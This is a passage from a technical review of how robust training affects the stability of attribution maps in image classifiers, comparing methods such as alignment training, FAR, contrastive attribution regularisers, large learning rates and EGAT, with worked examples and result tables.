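Li and colleagues used photographs from four wildlife cameras, training on three locations and testing on the fourth. Average accuracy rose from 46.1% with ordinary training to 53.0% with their method. A measure of whether the highlighted pixels support the prediction rose from 0.584 to 0.644. The consistency penalty fell by 78% on the new locations.

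A low consistency penalty isn't enough to show that the maps are better. A map that spreads credit evenly over all pixels could satisfy the consistency condition, so DRE also penalises the 1-norm of the maps. In a test on another image collection, the 1-norm term alone reduced the consistency penalty to 0.364 of its value under ordinary training, while the full method reduced it only to 0.773. But accuracy was 71.2% with the 1-norm term alone and 80.2% with the full method. These penalty figures need some caution, since the paper's main comparison gives the full method a much lower value for the same test collection.

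ERI-D compares averages. Let $\bar E_P$ be the mean explanation of inputs drawn from $P$, and $\bar E_{P'}$ the mean for a second distribution $P'$. The score is

$$\text{ERI-D} = \frac{1}{1 + d(\bar E_P, \bar E_{P'})},$$

so a score of 1 means that the two averages are identical. Sengupta and colleagues designed it for mild, natural shifts and explicitly exclude adversarial ones. They do give a condition under which the score has a worst-case guarantee. If explanations change by at most $L$ per unit of distance between inputs, the mean explanation changes by at most $L$ times the Wasserstein distance of order 1. With $L = 2$ and a distance of 0.05, the score is at least 0.91 for every $P'$ that close to $P$. For Integrated Gradients, no finite $L$ may exist. The map of $\min(x_1, x_2)$, for example, switches completely between inputs on either side of the line where the features are equal,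 however close together the inputs are.

Averaging the maps before comparing them can also hide large changes. Suppose half the inputs have the map $(1, 0)$ and half $(0, 1)$, and a shift in the data exchanges them. Every map changes completely, but the mean stays at $(0.5, 0.5)$, so ERI-D is 1, the highest possible score. The objective of Chen and colleagues pairs each point with its destination, so changes at different points can't cancel. A method that gives the same explanation for every input also scores 1, so Sengupta and colleagues describe reliability as necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation. Their main comparison of explanation methods covers noise, redundant features, time and model updates, but not ERI-D.

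Research on data attribution, which scores training examples instead of input features, has used a worst case over a Wasserstein ball. In *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution*, Li, Li and Chen (2025) ask how much one training example's influence on a prediction could change if the training distribution moved within a Wasserstein-1 ball. They compute an interval from the lowest to the highest influence, approximated to first order in the ball's radius. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the intervals computed with Euclidean distance were too wide to certify the order of any pair of training examples. With a distance adapted to the network's own features, they certified 68.7% of pairs. The two distances put different distributions in the ball, so the higher figure is a guarantee against a different set of shifts.

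## Whether robust predictions and robust attributions come together

For linear classifiers with a suitable loss, Chen and colleagues proved that penalising the size of attributions gives the same objective as adversarial training. No such theorem covers deep networks, so researchers have tested the link by experiment. They found that making a network's predictions robust usually makes its attribution maps more stable as well, but that stabilising the maps can leave the predictions with no robustness.

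### Alignment between map and image

An ordinary image classifier's gradient map usually looks like noise, while a viewer can often recognise the object in the map of a more robust network. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, explained the difference by alignment, which measures how closely the gradient points in the direction of the image itself. If $F$ is the score of the predicted label, the alignment at $x$ is

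$$a(x) = \frac{|\langle x, \nabla F(x)\rangle|}{\|\nabla F(x)\|_2}.$$

For a linear classifier that predicts the sign of $\langle w, x\rangle$, the gradient is $w$, and $a(x)$ equals the Euclidean distance from $x$ to the decision boundary. For example, if $w = (2, -1)$ and $x = (1, 0.5)$, then $a(x)$ and the distance are both $1.5/\sqrt 5 = 0.67$. So if two images have the same Euclidean norm, the one further from the boundary has the better-aligned map.

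A constant term in the score breaks this equality. Subtracting 1 from the score reduces the distance to $0.5/\sqrt 5 = 0.22$ and leaves the alignment at 0.67. Networks with rectified linear units contain many such constants, known as biases, and Etmann and colleagues show that each score of such a network has the form

$$F(x) = \langle x, \nabla F(x)\rangle + \beta(x),$$

where $\beta(x)$ is the contribution of the biases. For these networks they prove an upper bound on the distance to the boundary, estimated from a linear approximation. The bound is the alignment plus two error terms. One comes from the biases. The other appears because the distance depends on the gap between two labels' scores, while the map shows the gradient of only one score. If both terms are small, a network with a distant boundary must have a well-aligned map. A well-aligned map, however, doesn't imply a distant boundary.

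To test the relation, Etmann and colleagues trained 16 networks on MNIST and fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at seven settings, varying the strength of input-gradient regularisation. They estimated the distance to the boundary by running three kinds of attack on 1,000 images per network. The median alignment rose with the median distance on both data sets, although it levelled off on MNIST. They found that the relation holds on average but not always, and that it is stronger the closer a network is to linear.

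Alignment measures how closely a map resembles the image, which is separate from whether the map stays the same under attack. A linear classifier's gradient map, for example, never changes, even if it looks little like the image. Alignment also depends on how the image is encoded. A black pixel adds nothing to the inner product if its value is 0, but it can contribute if its value is $-1$.

### Training for alignment

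In *On the Benefits of Attributional Robustness* (2019), Singh, Kumari and colleagues made alignment a training target. As Ivankay and colleagues describe the method, it adds this penalty to the classification loss:

$$\max_{x' \in N(x, \varepsilon)} \log\Big(1 + \exp\big(\cos(\nabla F_r(x'), x) - \cos(\nabla F_y(x'), x)\big)\Big).$$

Here $F_y$ is the score of the true label, $F_r$ is the score of its strongest rival, and $\cos$ is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The penalty is low when the true label's gradient resembles the image and the rival's doesn't, even at the worst point in the uncertainty set. It doesn't compare two maps directly, but two maps that both resemble the same image must resemble each other. If each has a cosine of 0.9 with the image, their cosine with each other is at least 0.62.

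Sarkar and colleagues tabulate results for alignment training and adversarial training with a wide residual network. On Flower, the two methods produced about equally stable attribution maps. The top-$k$ intersection under attack was 79.8% for alignment training and 80.8% for adversarial training, and the Kendall correlations were also nearly equal. However, robust accuracy was 33.1% for alignment training, less than half the 69.9% for adversarial training. On GTSRB, alignment training produced more stable maps, with a top-$k$ intersection of 92.0% against 86.1%, and its robust accuracy was only 3 points lower.

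Sarkar and colleagues argue that making the map resemble the image moves the attribution away from the object when the object is darker than its surroundings or the background contains bright pixels. Ivankay and colleagues make a similar objection about MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, where most pixels are black and give the method nothing to optimise. On Fashion-MNIST, their version of alignment training reached a top-$k$ intersection of 48%, against 71% for adversarial training. Rescaling the pixels to run from $-1$ to 1 raised this only to 50%.

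### Sparser maps

Adversarial training also tends to concentrate a map on fewer features. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, analysed this effect for one-layer networks, using the loss $g(-y\langle w, x\rangle)$ and an infinity-norm ball. With a learning rate of 1, a training step on the worst-case input changes weight $i$ by

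$$\Delta w_i = g'\big(\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - y\langle w, x\rangle\big)\,\big(y x_i - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)\big).$$

The first factor is never negative, so the second determines the direction of the change. If a weak feature always has $yx_i = 0.05$, a small positive weight on it grows in ordinary training, where $\varepsilon = 0$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the second factor is $-0.05$ and the weight shrinks towards zero. A strong feature with $yx_i = 0.5$ has a factor of 0.4, so its weight still grows. Chalasani and colleagues prove that this holds on average for any group of features that is independent of the others given the label. In a one-layer network, Integrated Gradients gives zero attribution to a feature with zero weight, so sparse weights lead to sparse attribution maps.

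They found the same effect in convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with little loss of clean accuracy. It appeared with both Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP, another attribution method. Regularising the weights with the 1-norm made the maps of logistic regression models almost as sparse as adversarial training did, but it worked much less well in convolutional networks. The sparsity of a deep network's maps therefore doesn't seem to come simply from sparse weights.

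Chalasani and colleagues also prove that, for one-layer networks, ordinary training with a penalty on unstable attributions is equivalent to adversarial training. But their experiments on deep networks are about sparsity, which doesn't guarantee stability. For example, the attribution map of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ is as sparse as possible, yet when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are nearly equal, a tiny change in the input can switch all the attribution from one to the other.

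### Stable maps without robust predictions

Ivankay and colleagues tested stability in both directions. Their framework, FAR, has two training objectives. Let $I(x)$ be the attribution map of $x$ and $D$ a smooth measure of the difference between two maps. The first objective attacks only the map:

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{(x, y)} \Big\{\ell(\theta; x, y) + \lambda \max_{x' \in N(x, \varepsilon)} D\big(I(x'), I(x)\big)\Big\}.$$

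The second attacks the map and the prediction together:

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{(x, y)} \; \max_{x' \in N(x, \varepsilon)} \Big\{\ell(\theta; x', y) + \lambda D\big(I(x'), I(x)\big)\Big\}.$$

They tested a version of each, called AAT and AdvAAT, using Integrated Gradients with a black image as the baseline. Rank correlations have no useful gradient, so they used Pearson's correlation coefficient $r$ and set $D = (1 - r)/2$. $D$ is 0 for perfectly correlated maps and 1 for perfectly opposed ones. In the earlier example of an attack on four feature scores, the correlation is 0.6, so the penalty $D$ is 0.2.

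Setting $\lambda = 0$ in the second objective gives the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues, which Ivankay and colleagues present as evidence that FAR generalises adversarial training. But this only deletes the attribution term, and deleting any other penalty would give the same result, so it doesn't show a real connection between attributions and predictions. Chen and colleagues' derivation does, because it keeps the attribution term and uses completeness to turn it into the change in loss.

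The table gives robust accuracy followed by top-$k$ intersection. Restricted ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet.

| Data set | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | AAT | AdvAAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 12.1% / 43% | 92.7% / 52% | 0.0% / 76% | 77.1% / 77% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 11.0% / 43% | 69.9% / 71% | 0.01% / 80% | 41.4% / 81% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0% / 17% | 43.9% / 66% | 0.4% / 86% | 24.9% / 90% |
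| GTSRB | 14.7% / 39% | 66.7% / 72% | 26.9% / 75% | 65.9% / 84% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.0% / 8% | 68.2% / 81% | 0.02% / 91% | 61.1% / 90% |

Adversarial training made the maps more stable on all five data sets, as it did in Chen and colleagues' experiments. AAT made them even more stable, but its robust accuracy was below 1% on four of the five. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, this accuracy was lower than with ordinary training. Ivankay and colleagues conclude that robust predictions increase attribution robustness, but that robust attributions make predictions more robust only to a limited extent. They leave the explanation to future work.

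Part of the explanation follows from an inequality in Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*. They state it for changes to an image's background, but it holds for any change. If the gradient of a function $f$ changes by at most $\kappa$ per unit of distance, then

$$|f(x') - f(x)| \le \|\nabla f(x)\|\,\|x' - x\| + \frac{\kappa}{2}\|x' - x\|^2.$$

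A stable gradient map makes $\kappa$ small, but the first term depends on the size of the gradient. If the gradient is large and constant, a small move can still change the output a lot. The softmax classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked on MNIST is an extreme case because the gradient of each label's score is the same for every image. No attack that keeps the label can alter its gradient map, yet the classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered digits. AAT doesn't control the size of the gradient either, because Pearson's correlation stays the same when every score in a map is multiplied by 100.

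The test may also slightly favour networks with fragile predictions. In Ivankay and colleagues' algorithm, the attack on the map stops as soon as the predicted label changes, so the attacker has less room to alter the map of a network whose label changes easily. But this can't be the main reason for AAT's results, since the ordinary network on Restricted ImageNet also had a robust accuracy of 0.0%, yet kept only 8% of its top features.

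A network trained with AdvAAT can have both kinds of robustness, though usually with some loss of accuracy. Its robust accuracy was lower than with adversarial training on every data set, by 0.8 points on GTSRB and by 28.5 on Fashion-MNIST. When Ivankay and colleagues raised $\lambda$ on Fashion-MNIST, the maps became more stable until $\lambda$ reached about 1, while robust accuracy fell. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 72.2% for AdvAAT, 80.3% for adversarial training and 89.9% for ordinary training.

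### Penalising changes to important pixels

Chen and colleagues' IG-NORM and IG-SUM-NORM give equal weight to equal attribution changes at different pixels. Sarkar and colleagues argue that a change matters more at a pixel with a high attribution. They also object that Chen and colleagues ignore the attributions of the wrong labels, and propose one regulariser for each problem.

The first, the Class Attribution-based Contrastive Regularizer, uses the softmax function to turn each map into a distribution over pixels. Let $U$ be the uniform distribution, $P_y$ the distribution for the true label and $P_r$ the one for the most likely wrong label. The regulariser is

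$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U \,\|\, P_r) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U \,\|\, P_y).$$

Minimising this quantity concentrates the true label's map $P_y$ on a few pixels and spreads the wrong label's map $P_r$ evenly. With four pixels, $P_y = (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1)$ and a uniform $P_r$, its value is $-0.43$, and swapping the two maps changes it to $+0.43$.

The second, the Weighted Attribution Change Regularizer, compares the attribution $A_i$ of each pixel in the original image with its change $\Delta_i$ under perturbation. If the change has the opposite sign to the attribution, the penalty is $|\Delta_i|$. If the signs agree, the penalty is $|A_i\Delta_i|$, so the same increase gets a larger penalty at more important pixels. For example, the penalty for a rise of 0.1 is 0.05 at a pixel with an attribution of 0.5, and 0.001 at a pixel with an attribution of 0.01.

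This only partly answers their own objection. When an attack reduces an attribution, the penalty is the same at important and unimportant pixels, although a reduction at an important pixel is presumably worse. A small penalty for increases at unimportant pixels may also be a mistake, because such an increase can move a pixel into the top $k$.

Their definition of $\Delta$ is also a problem, because their equation 8 equates the integrated gradients between two inputs with the difference between the inputs' maps, and the two are not equal in general. In the earlier example, where the map of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ switches from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$, the second regulariser is at least 1 if $\Delta$ is the difference between the maps, but at most 0.01 if $\Delta$ is the integrated gradients between the inputs.

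Training adds both regularisers to the loss at a perturbed image. The adversary that finds this image maximises the same quantity as in IG-SUM-NORM with $\beta = 1$. Sarkar and colleagues report that training took at most 20–25% longer than with the method of Chen and colleagues, and they used the same attack settings for every method in their comparison:

| Data set | Measure | Adversarial training | IG-SUM-NORM | Sarkar and colleagues |
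|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Robust accuracy | 92.47% | 88.17% | 89.53% |
| | Top-$k$ intersection | 62.56% | 72.45% | 81.00% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Robust accuracy | 73.01% | 70.26% | 71.61% |
| | Top-$k$ intersection | 46.12% | 72.08% | 81.50% |
| GTSRB | Robust accuracy | 83.24% | 77.12% | 82.33% |
| | Top-$k$ intersection | 68.85% | 74.04% | 77.15% |
| Flower | Robust accuracy | 41.91% | 47.06% | 51.47% |
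| | Top-$k$ intersection | 55.87% | 66.33% | 69.50% |

Their method outperformed IG-SUM-NORM on both measures on every data set. Its robust accuracy was within 3 points of adversarial training's on three data sets and higher on Flower. So training that attacks both predictions and maps can make the maps more stable without losing much prediction robustness. Each regulariser also helped when used alone, with a top-$k$ intersection on MNIST of 76.6% for the first and 77.9% for the second.

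Sarkar and colleagues also asked ten people which of three networks' maps was truest to the object. Their own method got 70% of the choices on Flower. On MNIST it got 40%, against 30% each for adversarial training and IG-SUM-NORM, but with ten people that lead could be a single vote.

### How far to trust the stability scores

Ivankay and colleagues tried seven kinds of starting weights on MNIST, and the choice affected the stability scores of simple gradient maps after ordinary training and AAT as well as after adversarial training. The table gives the mean score for each type of training, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

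| Training | Robust accuracy | Top-$k$ intersection | Kendall correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 18% (9–27%) | 0.13 (0.03–0.20) |
| Adversarial | 93% (89–94%) | 25% (11–40%) | 0.17 (0.01–0.55) |
| AAT | 7% (4–9%) | 36% (30–39%) | 0.25 (0.18–0.28) |

AAT had the best averages and varied least. Adversarial training had a higher mean Kendall correlation than ordinary training, but only because of two very high values. It lowered the correlation with the other five kinds of starting weights. This is the clearest exception to the general finding that robust predictions bring stable maps, though it applies to simple gradient maps on one easy data set. It shows that comparing methods on a single network can easily give the wrong ranking.

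The scores also depend on how the attack smooths rectified linear units. Ivankay and colleagues kept the network and its maps as they were and replaced only the second derivative, using that of the softplus function:

$$\beta\, \sigma(\beta t)\big(1 - \sigma(\beta t)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}.$$

Here $t$ is the input to the unit and $\beta$ sets the sharpness of the curve. At $t = 1$ the value is 0.20 for $\beta = 1$ and 0.0005 for $\beta = 10$. With a sharp curve, the attacker therefore gets almost no signal from most units, and the maps look stable because the attack fails.

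*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) avoids replacing the rectified linear units by attributing the logarithm of the label's probability instead of its score. The conversion from scores to probabilities is curved, so second derivatives exist even with these units. But this curvature almost vanishes on images that the network classifies very confidently, so the attack may still be weak there.

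Rank measures also don't always match what a viewer sees. If a bright line one pixel wide moves sideways by one pixel, the map looks almost the same, but the top-$k$ intersection can fall to zero. Two measures can also lead to different conclusions about the same networks. On MNIST, Ivankay and colleagues found a top-$k$ intersection of 52% for both alignment training and adversarial training, but a Kendall correlation of 0.40 for alignment training and 0.19 for adversarial training.

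As with accuracy, a guarantee needs a bound that holds for every possible attack, here an upper bound on the change in the map. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, derive one for the gradient map $I$ of a one-layer model $f(x) = H(\langle w, x\rangle)$:

$$\|I(x') - I(x)\|_2 \le \Big(\sup_t |H''(t)|\Big)\,\|w\|_2^2\,\|x' - x\|_2.$$

If $H$ is the logistic function, its second derivative is at most 0.096 in absolute value. With $w = (2, -1)$ and an input change of length 0.1, the attribution map can change by at most 0.048, and doubling the weights quadruples this bound. The bound for Integrated Gradients also depends on the slope of $H$ and the distance to the baseline. These results identify curvature and large weights as causes of instability, but they don't cover deep networks. In a one-layer model, as in a linear classifier, the features' order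 of importance never changes, so the bound limits only changes in the map's size.

### A larger learning rate

The three 2026 papers introduced above also propose changes to training. The simplest, from Mehrpanah and colleagues, is to use a learning rate close to the highest at which training is stable. With such large steps, training can't settle where the loss curves sharply. If the loss for one parameter is $h\theta^2/2$, where $h$ is the curvature, each gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $\theta$ by $1 - \eta h$, and training diverges when $h > 2/\eta$. At $\eta = 0.1$, it diverges from any minimum with a curvature above 20.

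This limits how sharply the loss curves as the parameters change, while map stability depends on how sharply it curves as the input changes. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that a higher learning rate leads to lower expected input curvature, assuming that training is close to convergence, that the loss is twice differentiable, and that a ratio involving each layer's values, weights and input gradients doesn't fall as the learning rate rises.

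They trained a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. A vision transformer relates patches of an image through attention weights. To measure sensitivity, they scaled the maps before and after an attack to length 1, took the distance between them and subtracted a penalty for changing the output. Without the penalty, a sensitivity of 0.10 corresponds to an angle of 6° between the maps, and 0.61 to an angle of 36°.

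| Training | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 sensitivity | Transformer accuracy | Transformer sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Adversarial | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Large learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |
| Softplus units swapped in after training | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |

In Mehrpanah and colleagues' experiments, a large learning rate reduced the ResNet's sensitivity as much as the input-gradient penalty did, and more than adversarial training did. It required no extra computation, while the penalty made training about four times as slow. However, the adversarial training appears to use a one-step attack, since the paper lists only one input gradient per update for it. The ordinary ResNet was also 6 points less accurate than the one trained with the large learning rate, so some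 of the improvement may come from a poorly chosen learning rate in the baseline. The main comparison doesn't measure robust accuracy, so it can't show whether the more stable maps came with more robust predictions.

The last row shows that a stability score means little on its own. Replacing the ResNet's units after training made its maps perfectly stable but reduced its accuracy to that of random guessing. Mehrpanah and colleagues warn against relying on a single robustness measure or on several correlated ones, and cite Kamath and colleagues (2024) on correlated measures.

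The benefit didn't extend to maps built from a transformer's attention weights. These weights sum to 1, and larger learning rates let a network concentrate them on fewer patches, so an attack can move more weight. If all the weight is on one of two patches, an attack could move it all to the other, but weights that must stay near one half each can hardly change. When Mehrpanah and colleagues used a form of attention whose weights needn't sum to 1, a larger learning rate made these maps more stable too, though the result depended strongly on the activation function.

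### Smoothing inside the network

Bhusal and colleagues added a small filter after the first block of an adversarially trained network, which blurs the block's output and adds the result back to the original. They compared ordinary training, adversarial training and adversarial training with the filter on 1,000 images per data set that all three networks classified correctly. The table gives the results for simple gradient maps. The Gini index measures sparsity, and a lower output-side score means a more stable map.

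| Data set | Measure | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Robust accuracy | 9.5% | 67.7% | 66.8% |
| | Gini index | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| | Output-side score | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy | 4.8% | 54.3% | 53.9% |
| | Gini index | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| | Output-side score | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| Imagenette | Robust accuracy | 1.6% | 12.2% | 13.5% |
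| | Gini index | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| | Output-side score | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser, as Chalasani and colleagues had found, and more stable when Bhusal and colleagues added random noise to the images. But the output-side score, which compares the change in the map with the change in the network's output, got worse on all three data sets. Bhusal and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off, in which the map may change a lot even when the output hardly changes.

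The score can also rise when the maps become more stable. Suppose an ordinary network's map changes by 0.2 and its output by 0.4, a ratio of 0.5. If adversarial training reduces both changes to 0.1, the ratio rises to 1, although the map changes half as much. Adversarial training aims to keep the output steady, so a higher ratio doesn't prove that the training made the maps worse. The filter lowered the score in every case, but for these maps the score stayed above its level under ordinary training. The Imagenette results are also weak evidence about robust predictions, because adversarial training raised robust accuracy there only to 12.2%.

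In a separate study, 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated simple gradient maps from 1 to 5. The mean rating for whether a map gave enough information was 2.08 for ordinary training, 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 with the filter. For trust in the classification, the means were 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14. The filtered network's map was chosen as the most comprehensible by 58% of the students. These ratings do not measure how stable the maps are under attack.

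### Telling the network where to look

A map can be perfectly stable and still highlight the wrong part of an image. Chen, Chen and colleagues therefore combine adversarial training with guidance about where the network should look. Their method, EGAT, uses Grad-CAM, an attribution method that produces a coarse heat map from one of the network's convolutional layers. To the ordinary classification loss, it adds three terms:

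- **Stability.** This term penalises differences between the original and an attacked image, both in the predicted probabilities and in the heat maps.
- **Guidance.** This term penalises differences between the heat map and a grey version of the image, which stands in for human notes on where the object is.
- **Blending.** This term blends two images with the same label and requires a correct prediction and a matching blend of their maps, like the DRE method of Li and colleagues. It also penalises the size of the maps.

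The stability term's attack uses projected gradient descent on the classification loss. Unlike FAR's adversary, it searches for a wrong prediction. The penalty then measures how much the map changes at that point, but a different perturbation might change the map much more without affecting the prediction. When the object is dark, using a grey image as a guide also carries the same risk as alignment training.

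The EGAT experiments used four collections of photographs and four wildlife cameras, with a ResNet-50 and a 10-step attack with $\varepsilon = 0.02$. They also measured the comprehensiveness and sufficiency of the explanations. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the label's probability when the highlighted region is removed, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the fall when only that region is kept, so lower is better. The table gives averages over the eight data sets, calculated from the paper's results.

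| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.8% | 13.1% | 32.6 | 25.1 |
| IG-NORM | 85.3% | 19.7% | 32.4 | 18.5 |
| EGAT | 85.7% | 56.5% | 42.0 | 34.3 |

EGAT had by far the highest robust accuracy, with no loss of clean accuracy on average. The main comparison doesn't include plain adversarial training or TRADES, and EGAT's penalty on changes in the predicted probabilities is very similar to the one in TRADES. Much of the gain could therefore come from that penalty rather than from the explanation terms. However, Chen, Chen and colleagues report that removing any of the added terms lowered either robustness or explanation quality.

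The explanation scores don't track robust accuracy. EGAT did better than IG-NORM on comprehensiveness for seven of the eight data sets, but worse on sufficiency for seven. Chen, Chen and colleagues suggest that EGAT may highlight parts of an object that aren't the most useful for recognising it, such as a cat's paws instead of its face. They also argue that EGAT's predictions are provably more stable than those of standard adversarial training when the background changes. The proof gives an upper bound that falls when the network relies less on the background and its maps change more slowly, but it doesn't show that EGAT training produces such a network.
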